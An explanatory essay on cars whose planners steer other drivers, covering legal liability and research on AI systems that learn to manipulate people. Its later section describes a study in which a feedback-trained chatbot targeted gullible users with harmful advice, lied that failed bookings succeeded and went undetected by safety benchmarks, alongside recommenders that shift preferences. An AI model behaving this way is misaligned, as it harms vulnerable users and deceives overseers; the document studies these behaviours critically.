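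But the car would still have to use the least objectionable method that works. Flashing its brake lights without slowing, to frighten the driver behind into dropping back, would be a bluff. The good cause wouldn't justify it, because an open method is available.

Chari and colleagues also used the controller to sort simulated drivers on a three-lane road into lanes with others who wanted to travel at similar speeds. The average speed rose, and drivers came closer to the speeds they wanted. Influence is easier to defend when it helps drivers do what they were already trying to do. The justification for slowing the tailgater is other people's safety, but a company could use the same software to slow him down for its own convenience.

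### Could the EU's ban apply?

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, and the ban isn't limited to words and images. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 as its negotiating position. That version prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps these conditions with minor wording changes.

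An open merge would almost certainly be legal under this clause. The driver makes a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, but she is well informed. The bluff is much more likely to be prohibited, because it deprives her of the fact she most needs. Franklin and colleagues complain that the draft doesn't define its main terms. Following Carroll and colleagues, they propose to identify purposefully manipulative techniques by incentives, intent and covertness, and the bluffing planner met all three criteria.

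Their proposed definition of deception fits traffic less well because it covers attempts to distort a *user's* understanding, and the driver whom the car bluffs isn't its user. The Act's wording suits bystanders better because it refers to a person.

Significant harm is a harder condition to meet. Two seconds of delay isn't significant, and a single bluff is very unlikely to injure anyone. But the ban applies to putting a system on the market as well as to each use, so it seems reasonable to judge the harm across all the cars. If one bluff in a million led to an injury and a fleet bluffed a million times a year, the chance of at least one injury in a year would be about 63%. Small burdens on the same person might also count together, since Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, reads the Act as covering significant harms that build up over time. It would still be hard to show that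 repeated braking had significantly harmed any one commuter.

A second clause bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The 2023 draft counted "known or predicted personality traits" among these, which could have covered a planner that predicts who is timid. The final Act dropped those words and lists only age, disability and social or economic situation. It might still cover a planner that pressed older drivers because of their age, if the harm were serious enough, but it would not cover one that pressed cautious drivers of all ages.

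The largest obstacle to applying the Act's ban on manipulation is the Act's scope. Before a car model can go on sale in the EU, a national authority has to certify that it meets the safety rules, a process called type approval. Article 2(2) of the final Act applies only a few of its provisions to high-risk AI in products covered by such rules, and driving software in a type-approved car would very probably count as such AI. Article 5, which contains the bans, isn't one of those provisions. Lawmakers may have wanted only to avoid duplicating technical rules, not to let cars use techniques banned everywhere else, but the text gives little support for that reading.

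The European Commission does have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements cover areas such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but don't mention manipulation. If the EU wants to stop cars from bluffing, it will probably have to prohibit bluffing in the vehicle rules.

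## Who is liable when a driver crashes while avoiding an automated car?

In the United States, Germany and Great Britain, a driver who swerves away from a merging robotaxi and hits a barrier may have a claim against the company behind the robotaxi, even if the two cars never touched. The three jurisdictions differ over whether she must show that the robotaxi drove badly. In practice, her claim may fail because she can't prove what the robotaxi did.

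In the earlier motorway merge example, the driver is travelling at 30 metres per second when a robotaxi moves in 20 metres ahead of her at 25 metres per second. She notices it after 2.5 seconds, when the gap is down to 7.5 metres. Braking at about 1.7 m/s² would still prevent a collision, but she swerves into the barrier. The robotaxi is not hit and drives on. Her injuries and repairs cost 100,000 in the local currency.

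She will argue that the robotaxi took her space and gave her about a second to react. The company will answer that most drivers would have braked gently. Lawyers divide such a dispute into duty (whether the company had to take care to protect her), breach (whether it failed to), causation and shared fault. Duty is the easiest to establish, because people who put vehicles on the road owe care to those around them.

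### The United States: proving fault

Each American state has its own accident law. In California, where many robotaxis operate, the driver could sue for negligence, but she would have to prove that the company did not take reasonable care and that this was a substantial cause of her injuries. The state's Vehicle Code helps her because it forbids leaving a lane until the move can be made with reasonable safety.

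The company can't defend the merge just by showing that people usually brake. If 3 in 100 drivers don't, a court can ask whether saving a few seconds justified the risk to those three. This comparison resembles the yielding threshold, but the court counts the other driver's losses as well as the company's.

A driver who hits a barrier while avoiding a merging automated car can prove causation even if the cars never touched, since swerving is a predictable response to a car entering one's path. She must still show that she would not have crashed without the merge. The company might reply that she was already drifting towards the barrier, or was avoiding some other car.

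She could also sue over the software's design. California lets injured bystanders bring product liability claims. Under one of its tests, once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. She might propose a safer alternative, such as a planner with a higher yielding threshold. A design claim suits a complaint about what a planner optimises, but she would probably need software experts, who could cost more than her claim is worth.

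The company will blame her for swerving. In many states, she can respond with the sudden-emergency doctrine, which requires a person facing unexpected danger only to act as a reasonably careful person would in the same situation, even if a calmer choice would have been safer. Under California's standard jury instruction, the doctrine doesn't protect anyone who caused the emergency, so the company couldn't use it to excuse the merge if its car created the danger. The doctrine also wouldn't excuse her for looking at her phone during those 2.5 seconds.

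If a jury finds her 30% at fault, California reduces her damages to $70,000. Texas would do the same, but would award her nothing if she were more than 50% at fault. Maryland and Virginia generally bar a driver from recovering any damages if her own negligence contributed to the crash, so the outcome there could depend entirely on the sudden-emergency argument.

### When nobody can identify the car

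If she doesn't know whose car it was, she may turn to her own uninsured-motorist cover, which can pay for injuries that an unidentified driver causes. California's Insurance Code requires that the unidentified car touched her or her car. South Carolina accepts a sworn statement from an independent witness instead. These rules protect insurers from people who doze off, hit a barrier and blame a car that never existed, but they also exclude honest drivers who avoid hitting the other car.

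A robotaxi is easier to trace than most cars because it usually carries a company's name, and the company can check which vehicle was there at the time. A privately owned Tesla running supervised software looks like any other Tesla, and its driver may not know that someone crashed behind him.

### Germany: no fault and no contact needed

Under German law, a driver who crashes while avoiding an automated car does not have to prove that anyone drove badly. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper liable for harm that arises from its operation, and a robotaxi's keeper would normally be the company that runs it.

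Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) has repeatedly applied this rule to crashes without contact. BGH's *Haftung bei Kfz-Unfall* (2016) holds that the vehicle's driving, or some other effect it had on traffic, must have contributed to the harm, and that its mere presence at the scene isn't enough. The local court in Neu-Ulm (AG Neu-Ulm) repeated this test in *Betriebsgefahr und "berührungsloser" Unfall* (2023) and dismissed the claim, so claimants can lose even though they don't have to prove fault.

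She would not have to prove that swerving was her only option. In a ruling carried by the legal database Omnilex (2010), the BGH rejected the reasoning of a lower court, which had asked whether the driver who swerved had reason to fear a collision and whether swerving was defensible, for example because he could no longer brake in time.

A BGH judgment of December 2024, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces in full, closely resembles the robotaxi case. A woman pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a refuse lorry. An oncoming car braked hard, and the motorcyclist behind it braked so hard that his wheels locked. He fell without touching either car and was badly hurt. His motorcycle had no anti-lock brakes, and another motorcyclist behind him stopped safely.

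The BGH held that his injuries arose from the operation of the woman's car, because he would not have braked if she had stayed in her lane. It did not matter that she had influenced him only through the car in between, or that he had panicked. Nor did it matter whether the oncoming driver had braked for no good reason, as she claimed. On this reasoning, the robotaxi's keeper could also be liable to a motorcyclist who falls while braking behind the swerving driver.

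Dividing the loss was harder. The first court had awarded the motorcyclist nothing. An appeal court made the woman and her insurer liable for 40% of his losses, but the BGH set this aside and sent the case back because the appeal court had reinterpreted the witnesses' evidence against the woman without hearing them again. It had also relied on an expert who simply assumed that the motorcyclist was following at a distance of six or seven metres.

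The BGH accepted that a motorcyclist who falls and only by chance avoids hitting the vehicle ahead can face the same presumption of fault as a driver who hits it. But a driving error counts for less if it doesn't also break a legal duty, and the general duty to avoid harming others doesn't cover a mistake that endangers only the person who makes it. The driver in our example hit someone else's barrier, so that distinction might not help her.

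The company could escape the claim by proving that even an ideal driver could not have avoided the crash. The BGH asks both whether such a driver would have got into the dangerous situation and how he would have reacted once in it. If the robotaxi merged into a short gap because it expected her to brake, the company would struggle to meet that standard.

### Great Britain: a claim against the insurer

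In Great Britain, the driver would claim against the robotaxi's insurer. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself and someone suffers damage as a result. The vehicle need only have partly caused the accident, and the Act doesn't mention contact.

The driver who crashed must prove that the automated car caused the crash, but not that its software was defective or the company careless. The Act doesn't define "caused", so the courts will have to decide whether a car that merges lawfully, with plenty of room, causes a crash when another driver panics. The BGH asks whether the car influenced the other driver, but a British court might require more than that.

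The insurer can reduce what it pays if the driver who crashed was partly to blame. To decide the reduction, the court treats the automated car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault. The Act doesn't specify how much blame to assign to a car that did nothing wrong. Once the insurer has settled with the driver, it can recover money from anyone else who was liable to her, such as the manufacturer, so the company that designed the planner may eventually bear the cost.

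These rules cover only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. In ordinary trials, the driver or operator remains responsible, according to the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits local authority and transport body roles*. If the merging car were in such a trial, the driver who crashed while avoiding it would have to prove negligence in the usual way.

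The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps the insurer's liability but replaces the list with a system of authorisation. It also changes the definition of "driving itself". Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle is driving itself if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Under the amended version, it is driving itself if it is travelling with an authorised automation feature engaged, which a log can record more directly.

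The 2024 Act is coming into force in stages. Its rules on passenger permits took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). But its amendments to the 2018 Act did not take effect when the 2024 Act became law. Under the government's guidance for pilot operators, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, successful applicants' vehicles are listed under the 2018 Act. The older wording of the 2018 Act may therefore apply to the first British robotaxis.

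| | California | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she would usually claim against | The operator or manufacturer | The keeper and its insurer | The insurer |
| What she must show about the robotaxi | Careless driving or a defective design | That its driving influenced hers | That it at least partly caused the accident |
| Effect of a panicked swerve | A jury may excuse it as a response to an emergency | It doesn't rule out liability but may reduce the award | It may reduce the award |
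| What she receives if she is 30% to blame | $70,000 | €70,000 | £70,000 |

### Crashes that leave no mark on the car

A company has to learn about a no-contact crash before it can report it, and impact sensors won't register one. The robotaxi's cameras may have recorded the other driver's swerve, but someone has to know to check the footage.

American federal rules cover such crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as involving a physical impact, but the automated car doesn't have to be part of that impact. The car counts as involved if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact by steering, braking, accelerating or through some other aspect of its operation. A crash in which a driver hits a barrier while avoiding a merging robotaxi meets that definition.

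The company has five days after learning of the crash to report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed in any vehicle, any vehicle was towed away, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. Less serious no-contact crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

The injured driver can trigger the company's duty to report the crash by filing a claim or a lawsuit. A news story also counts as notice, and the company can't delay its report until it has verified the allegation. Failing to report can cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day. A report doesn't establish that the automated car was at fault.

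Near the Golden Gate Bridge, an SUV driver trying to get around a stopped Waymo hit a pickup truck. A rule whose definition covered only damage to the automated car would have excluded this crash.

The order still has gaps. If the driver swerves onto the grass and stops without hitting anything, there is no crash to report. Companies also have a lighter duty to report crashes involving supervised systems such as Tesla's. If the merging car had been a Tesla under human supervision, and the other driver's car needed towing but nobody went to hospital and no airbag deployed, Tesla would not have to report the crash. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of its written account confidential, and that account is the part of the report most likely to explain why someone swerved.

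In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the 2025 version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that underreport. As of June 2026, NHTSA's crash data page listed no later amendment.

California police can also create a record by sending the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. They have been able to do this since July 2026 under AB 1777, a state law. Before that, they couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. The notice isn't a fine and doesn't compensate anyone. An officer called to the barrier may also have only the injured driver's account of the merge, since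 the robotaxi has left.

The British system allows a broader inquiry. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, government inspectors will be able to investigate an incident on a road if it arises from an authorised automated vehicle's presence there and causes, or could cause, damage. This includes near misses, and the vehicle's driving need not have influenced anyone. The inspectors can require people to hand over information, but their purpose is to reduce risk, not to establish blame, so their work may do more to prevent future crashes than to help a driver who has already crashed.

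### Who gets the logs?

When two human drivers disagree about a merge, a court often has little evidence besides their memories. A robotaxi may have recorded its own path, the other driver's path, when it began to merge and how much room there was. The German expert who had to assume a following distance of six or seven metres could have measured it from such a recording.

An influence-aware planner might also have logged its predictions. If it logged a 97% probability that she would yield, the company would find it hard to argue that her failure to brake was unforeseeable, because its own software had given that a 3% chance. A logged prediction that she would keep driving normally if the car stayed in its lane would support her claim that the merge caused the crash, although it would only be a model's forecast. A planner built on the 2016 formulation would have no such percentage to log,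 but she could ask why the company ignored the possibility that she wouldn't brake.

The logs could also defeat her claim if they show that she was speeding, or that she had already begun to leave her lane when the robotaxi moved.

The company the driver would sue holds the car's recordings. In an American lawsuit, she can demand the relevant ones through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. But she usually has to sue first, and a company that doesn't know about the crash may delete its recordings as a matter of routine. She therefore has good reason to send a letter promptly asking the company to preserve the data.

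The British legislation leaves much of this open. The 2024 Act allows regulations to make companies share information with public authorities and private businesses, including insurers. The law firm Kennedys (2024) says that insurers will need the data to establish who or what was in control, and that later regulations will set out the detail. Another law firm, DWF, stresses in *Clearing the road ahead* the need for time-stamped records showing whether the car was driving itself. Who or what was in control determines which liability rules apply, but resolving a dispute over a swerve also requires data on the few seconds of movement before it. The injured driver is claiming against the insurer, so giving the insurer the data first puts her at a disadvantage unless she can get it too.

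In Germany, section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires keepers of driverless cars to store data on conflicts, including near misses. Third parties can demand the data they need for a claim under section 7 if the car was involved in the event. But the car has to detect the conflict first, and if its planner classifies a driver's swerve as an ordinary lane change, the car might not save any data.

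### What a swerve costs the planner

Companies consider safety for many reasons besides lawsuits, but liability makes them pay for harm to people outside the car. If a company never pays for no-contact crashes, and its planner counts only the company's own losses, the planner gives no weight to making someone swerve off the road.

In the earlier merge example, the car gained 4 by going first and lost 36 on average if the other driver didn't yield. Suppose the 36 includes contact crashes but not harm to drivers who crash while avoiding the car, and that this harm averages another 24 per failed merge. For a driver who yields 92% of the time, the table shows how the car's decision changes with the share of that harm the company pays for.

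| Share of no-contact harm the company pays | Loss if she doesn't yield | Yielding threshold | Value of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 0.900 | +0.80 |
| 35% | 44.4 | 0.917 | +0.13 |
| 70% | 52.8 | 0.930 | −0.54 |
| All | 60 | 0.938 | −1.12 |

The 35% in the second row is the share the company would pay if half the injured drivers could prove their claims and each lost 30% of her award for being partly to blame. That isn't enough to stop the car from merging. If every injured driver could prove her claim, the share would rise to 70% and the car would wait. Better access to logs could therefore change how the car drives, as well as help the people who sue.

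Leaving out no-contact crashes also distorts the choice between two dangerous merges. Suppose both merges cause crashes equally often and do equal harm, but in one, other drivers hit the back of the automated car, and in the other, they swerve into a barrier. A planner that counts only contact crashes will choose the second. Engineers could unintentionally introduce the same bias by choosing the software version with the fewest recorded impacts.

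A court judgment changes a planner's weights only if the company traces its losses to particular manoeuvres and changes the software. This can be difficult because claims may take years to settle, while software can change every few weeks, and an insurer may spread the cost over a whole fleet. A company that drives millions of miles has enough claims to identify those manoeuvres, whereas an individual driver may cause one such crash in his life, or none.

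### Which rule makes both sides careful?

Liability affects the human driver as well as the company. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) set out the standard economic model, in which each side can spend something on care to make an accident less likely. Suppose care costs the company and the driver 4 each. Crashes cost 20 on average if neither takes care, 12 if one does and 6 if both do. The total cost of crashes and care is lowest, at 14, when both are careful.

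| Liability rule | Operator | Driver | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator never pays | Careless | Careful | 16 |
| The operator always pays in full | Careful | Careless | 16 |
| The operator pays only if it was careless | Careful | Careful | 14 |
| The operator pays unless the driver was careless | Careful | Careful | 14 |

If nobody could prove no-contact crashes, the first rule would effectively apply to them. The second makes the driver careless only because the model assumes that money fully compensates her for her injuries. Real drivers have a strong reason to avoid a barrier whoever pays. Unlike the last rule, all three legal systems usually reduce a careless driver's award instead of refusing it, except in the few American states with a complete bar.

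The third and fourth rules lead operators to take the same care, but they differ in who pays for the crashes that still happen. Under the third, which resembles American negligence law, a careful operator doesn't pay for these crashes, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how many merges to make or how many cars to run. The operator does pay under the fourth, which is closer to the German and British rules, so it has a reason to limit both. Shavell's model distinguishes in this way between how carefully people act and how often they act.

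The third rule also depends on the court recognising carelessness. A court can see that the robotaxi merged into a 20-metre gap, but it can't easily tell whether the company set the yielding threshold too low across a million merges. If the company has to pay without proof of fault, it has a financial reason to find the right threshold, so nobody outside the company has to.

The case against this is that the company would also pay when people overreact to reasonable driving. If every swerve near a robotaxi could lead to a claim, the company might make its cars so cautious that they block traffic, and a few drivers might stage crashes. German law excludes some of these claims because it requires the car's driving to have influenced the other driver, and logs should reveal many of the staged crashes.

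Human drivers may also take less care if they think the roads have become safer. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models lawmakers, a manufacturer and human drivers who each adapt to the others. In its numerical examples, drivers could become less careful in this way, and the choice of liability rule affected how well everyone fared. The finding comes from a model, not observed traffic, but it gives a reason to keep reducing a driver's damages somewhat when she shares the fault. If the reduction is too large, though, the company pays little when its car merges ahead of someone who reacts badly, even if its software had predicted that she might.

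## Is this a case of AI learning to steer the people it models?

Liability can make a company pay when its car drives someone off the road, but the planner's reward would still depend on what other people do, which is why it makes them brake. Many other AI systems also have rewards that depend on people's behavior. A recommender system may earn reward when people click, and a chatbot when they press a thumbs-up button. AI safety researchers worry that such systems will learn to change people whenever that earns more reward than serving them.

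### Drawing the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses this worry with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its reward and others for other relevant factors, with an arrow wherever one affects another. If the arrows lead from the decision through a factor to the reward, the system may have a control incentive over that factor.

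In their example, a recommender decides which posts to show someone. The posts affect her opinions, and both affect how often she clicks, so the system may have a reason to change her opinions. For instance, it might favour posts that stir up strong emotions if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Her earlier opinions also affect her clicks, but the system can't have a control incentive over those because nothing it shows her can change the past.

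The diagram for the merging car has two paths:

car's plan → her response → car's reward

car's plan → car's reward

The lower path covers what the car gains or loses regardless of what she does, such as by keeping to the middle of its lane. The upper path runs through her braking and corresponds to the second term in the 2016 planner's gradient.

A path shows only that a control incentive is possible. To test for one, take the system's best decision and leave it as it is, but swap the person's response for the one that a different decision would have produced. Write U for the reward, X for her response and X_d for her response to some other decision d. The system has a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

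E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where E is the expected value given what the system has observed.

In the earlier merge example, the car's best decision with a driver who yields 97% of the time is to go, with a value of +2.80. If the car went but she responded as though it had stayed in its lane, she would keep her speed and the value would be −36. The car therefore has a control incentive over her. With a driver who yields 60% of the time, the best decision is to wait. Waiting has a value of zero in this example whatever she does, so changing her response would not change the value. The same diagram applies to both drivers, but the car has a control incentive only over the more cautious one.

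A control incentive isn't a fault in itself. The car that backed up at a four-way stop had one, and acted on it to let somebody else go first. Adding a courtesy term to the reward doesn't remove the incentive, because the car is then rewarded for making the driver comfortable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives. The diagrams help us find where a system could gain by changing someone, but we have to look at the objective to see which changes it rewards.

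### Cutting the path through the driver

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove a control incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to harm it through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part were what it would have been under some default action, so the system gains nothing by changing it.

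They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. Going the long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, which makes that route worth nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way.

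Farquhar and colleagues point out that a penalty of 11 for pushing people into rivers would also have worked. Their method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write the right penalty.

Applying it to the car is straightforward. The 2016 planner chooses the plan c that maximises R(x, c, ĥ(c)), where ĥ(c) is the driver's predicted response. A path-specific version would maximise

R(x, c, ĥ(c₀)),

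where c₀ is a default plan such as staying in lane. Her predicted response no longer changes with c, so the second term of the gradient disappears. The planner now expects her to hold her speed. Going ahead of her is therefore worth −36, however cautious she is, and the car waits. This is the "predict then plan" car that influence-aware planning was supposed to improve on.

Such a car could still merge if a driver slowed for her own reasons, just as the agent takes the short route once it is clear. That may be enough where drivers are courteous, but in a dense queue people often make room only for a car that is already moving in, so this car could wait a very long time.

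Influence-aware driving faces a dilemma because removing the car's incentive to influence people also removes much of its ability to merge. In the ice-cream example, 9 points of reward don't justify pushing someone into a river. But a driver who eases off the accelerator loses far less than the person pushed into the river, and a stuck car also delays the people behind it.

Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee safety either. Farquhar and colleagues add a condition they call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to harm it. Other drivers don't meet this condition well, because a car that ignores its effect on them can still make them brake or swerve. In Mustafa and colleagues' tests, the planner that ignored its own influence still crashed.

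A narrower restriction on the objective might avoid some of the dilemma. A driver may brake because she sees that a car is merging, or because she wrongly believes that it won't stop. An objective could block only the path through her false belief, which would remove the planner's reason to bluff but still let it merge openly. But the response model would have to separate these two causes of braking, and traffic recordings show only that she braked. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects over more than one time step without further assumptions. Engineers can make those assumptions in a simulator, but the planner may still bluff real drivers if the simulated driver's beliefs are unrealistic.

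### Recommenders that change what people want

Recommenders can gain by changing people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for one taste, or people who hold it strongly may click more. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose preferences changed as they saw content. One recommender learned by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, to maximise long-run engagement. It drove users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, used to approximate having no recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

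To judge these shifts, the researchers compared how much a user engaged with the items she chose with how much she would have engaged with the same items if her preferences had developed more naturally. A large difference suggests that the recommender had changed her preferences to suit what it was showing. On the evaluation measure, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, and the short-sighted one did 40% worse than a recommender with a penalty for such shifts.

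The penalty relied on a neural network that learned from past clicks how preferences change, then predicted how a new recommender would shift them. This network does much the same job as a car's response model, but the designers used it to restrain the recommender, so predicting how people will respond can evidently help limit influence as well as exert it.

These users were simulated with a formula from earlier work, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Their result shows that long-run optimisation can produce such influence even when nobody asks for it.

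Farquhar and colleagues tried their path-specific objective on a different simulated recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still moved because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences a little.

Cutting the path worked far better for the recommender than it would for the merging car, because a recommender can do its job by finding things a person already likes. A car can't enter a full lane unless a driver in that lane changes what they're doing.

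### Whose standards count if people change?

A system that gives weight to people's interests, instead of cutting the path, may still change what they object to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of AI decision-making, which treats a person's reward function as fixed, to cover this. In the extended model, the function can change, partly because of what the AI does, so the same event can be good by her old standards and bad by her new ones. The paper compares eight definitions of acting in her interests and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

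The same problem could arise on the road. Earlier, counting a loss of 3 for the driver's braking reduced the value of merging ahead of her to −0.11, so the car waited. Suppose that after a year of robotaxis cutting in, she has become resigned to it and minds each episode only 2. The value becomes

0.97 × (4 − 2) − 0.03 × 36 = +0.86,

and the car goes. A planner that looked a year ahead and used her later standards would gain by wearing her down. Using her original standards for ever would prevent that, but it would also ignore changes she has good reason to welcome. She might mind merges less because she has learned that the cars always leave her plenty of room.

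### Chatbots that singled out a few users

The closest parallel to pushing in front of cautious drivers is a chatbot experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small chatbot that had already had safety training. They repeatedly let it talk to simulated users, collected the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and retrained it to produce more of what the users liked.

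Some of these users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. The "gameable" ones gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, and the rest did not. Each conversation began with a description of the user, which for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It gave different answers to two users who were almost identical except for those traits. This happened even when the chatbot wasn't told outright that a user was gullible.

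An influence-aware planner does something similar when it waits for bold drivers and cuts in front of careful ones. Both systems do best by treating people differently according to how they respond. Neither can do this without telling people apart. According to Williams and colleagues, paid raters are harder to target than users because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the individual rating it. The chatbot can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, much as a planner with no information about individual drivers has to treat them all alike.

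Targeting also made the chatbot's behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data to the training mix improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the mix.

Another attempted fix was to have a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a test where the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking system failed. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk them out of the trip instead of lying. Similarly, if a car's planner is penalized only for making people brake hard, it could still earn reward from merges that make them brake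 gently.

The experiment had no real users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of the simulated ones gameable, so it doesn't show how many people would reward a chatbot for harming them. The chatbot was also small by today's standards, though the researchers found that harmful behaviour emerged in larger models too. They established that ordinary training on feedback can teach a chatbot to identify such people, if they exist and something in the conversation gives them away.

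A chatbot exploits a mistake when a gameable user approves of advice that is bad for her, but a careful driver is right to brake for a merging car. Teaching users to recognise bad advice would protect them from the chatbot, whereas teaching drivers not to brake would be dangerous.

### How close is the parallel?

The table compares the 2016 car with the recommender and the chatbot.

| | Car | Long-run recommender | Chatbot |
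|---|---|---|---|
| What raises its reward | Progress without a collision | Engagement | Good ratings |
| How it takes account of people's responses | An explicit response model | Reinforcement learning on simulated users | Repeated training on ratings |
| What it changes | Whether a driver brakes | What users like | Users' ratings, and sometimes their beliefs and actions |
| How long the effect lasts | Usually seconds | Potentially months or years | Potentially well after the conversation |
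| Whether people can see it | They see the car move | They see the posts but not the drift | They can't see that the booking failed |
| Who took part in the tests | Real people in a simulator | Simulated users | Simulated users |

The strongest similarity is that all three objectives leave out what the person would want for herself, which is why predicting her behaviour better needn't benefit her. The car and the chatbot also show that a system can treat susceptible people differently even when its objective isn't defined in terms of susceptibility.

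The systems are less alike in how they model people. The car's planner calculates how a driver would respond to each plan before the car moves. The chatbot had no separate component for predicting ratings, and its training strengthened whatever behavior had earned good ones. This makes the car easier to inspect, since engineers can check what its response model predicts a driver will do.

The designers' intentions differ too. The engineers behind the 2016 car wanted it to influence people, while a company that trains a chatbot on ratings presumably doesn't want it to encourage drug use. But engineers who want a car to merge don't necessarily want it to single out careful drivers, and that behavior could surprise them just as the chatbot's behavior surprised its developers.

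How long the effect lasts matters most when comparing the harm. A driver who brakes for two seconds has the same opinions and wishes afterwards. She can also complain about the car, whereas a person may be content with a recommender that has shifted their tastes.

### Planning for how a driver will change

Some of these differences shrink when the car plans beyond a single merge. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender can't get someone addicted in one step but might do so over many. Likewise, a car can't teach a driver to give way in one encounter, but it might if it meets her repeatedly.

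Sagheb and colleagues (2025) built their long-term planner for this situation. The car could use it to keep her driving defensively in later encounters. Changing her habits in this way is closer to what the recommender did than making her brake for a moment. Sagheb and colleagues consider the 2024 work on influenceable rewards one simplified version of their method, because it assumes that the way a person changes stays the same.

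In one simulation, a car tried to overtake 50 simulated drivers, 100 times each. Every driver started in front and changed lanes according to a rule that could change. The long-term planner got drivers out of its way significantly more often than a planner that learned their strategies but didn't allow for changes in the rule (p < .001).

This kind of planning can make influence longer-lasting and harder to see. Even a driver who sees each merge can't easily tell that a car held back on Monday so that she would still give way on Friday.

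These experiments paired one machine with one person at a time. Sagheb and colleagues say it is unclear how the method would scale to several people, because the calculation becomes intractable as the number of people grows. A motorway would be much harder than their simulator, so long-term influence by such a planner is more a concern about future designs than about cars now on the road.

### Is it just coordination?

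A sceptic could reply that this makes far too much of ordinary coordination between drivers over who goes first. Anyone who indicates to get into a busy lane has a control incentive over the driver behind, and nobody thinks that driver is being steered in a sinister sense.

Carroll and colleagues give the sceptic some support. They discuss a proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation, and object that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them. Some systems are useful only because they do. They give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which couldn't help students learn if it had no effect on what they believe. Students can also agree to that influence, or even ask for it.

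The sceptic has a strong case about deception. In the 2016 model, the driver foresees the car's whole plan. If the car planned to lunge and then back out, the modelled driver would know and hold her speed, so the planner would gain nothing by bluffing. The planner can mislead a real driver by accident, but it can't plan to, because its modelled driver never has a false belief. Researchers have rewarded a machine for keeping people uncertain, but they added that reward themselves. The chatbot that lied about bookings is much better evidence that a system can learn to deceive people without anyone writing deception into its objective.

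The argument from ordinary coordination is less convincing when it is applied to choosing which drivers to cut in front of. A human driver may also look for someone timid, but she has to guess, whereas a fleet could use a model trained on millions of encounters. The maths software also differs from a selfish planner because its reward is the student's own progress, while the planner's reward has no term for the driver who brakes.

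## How could pushiness be measured and limited?

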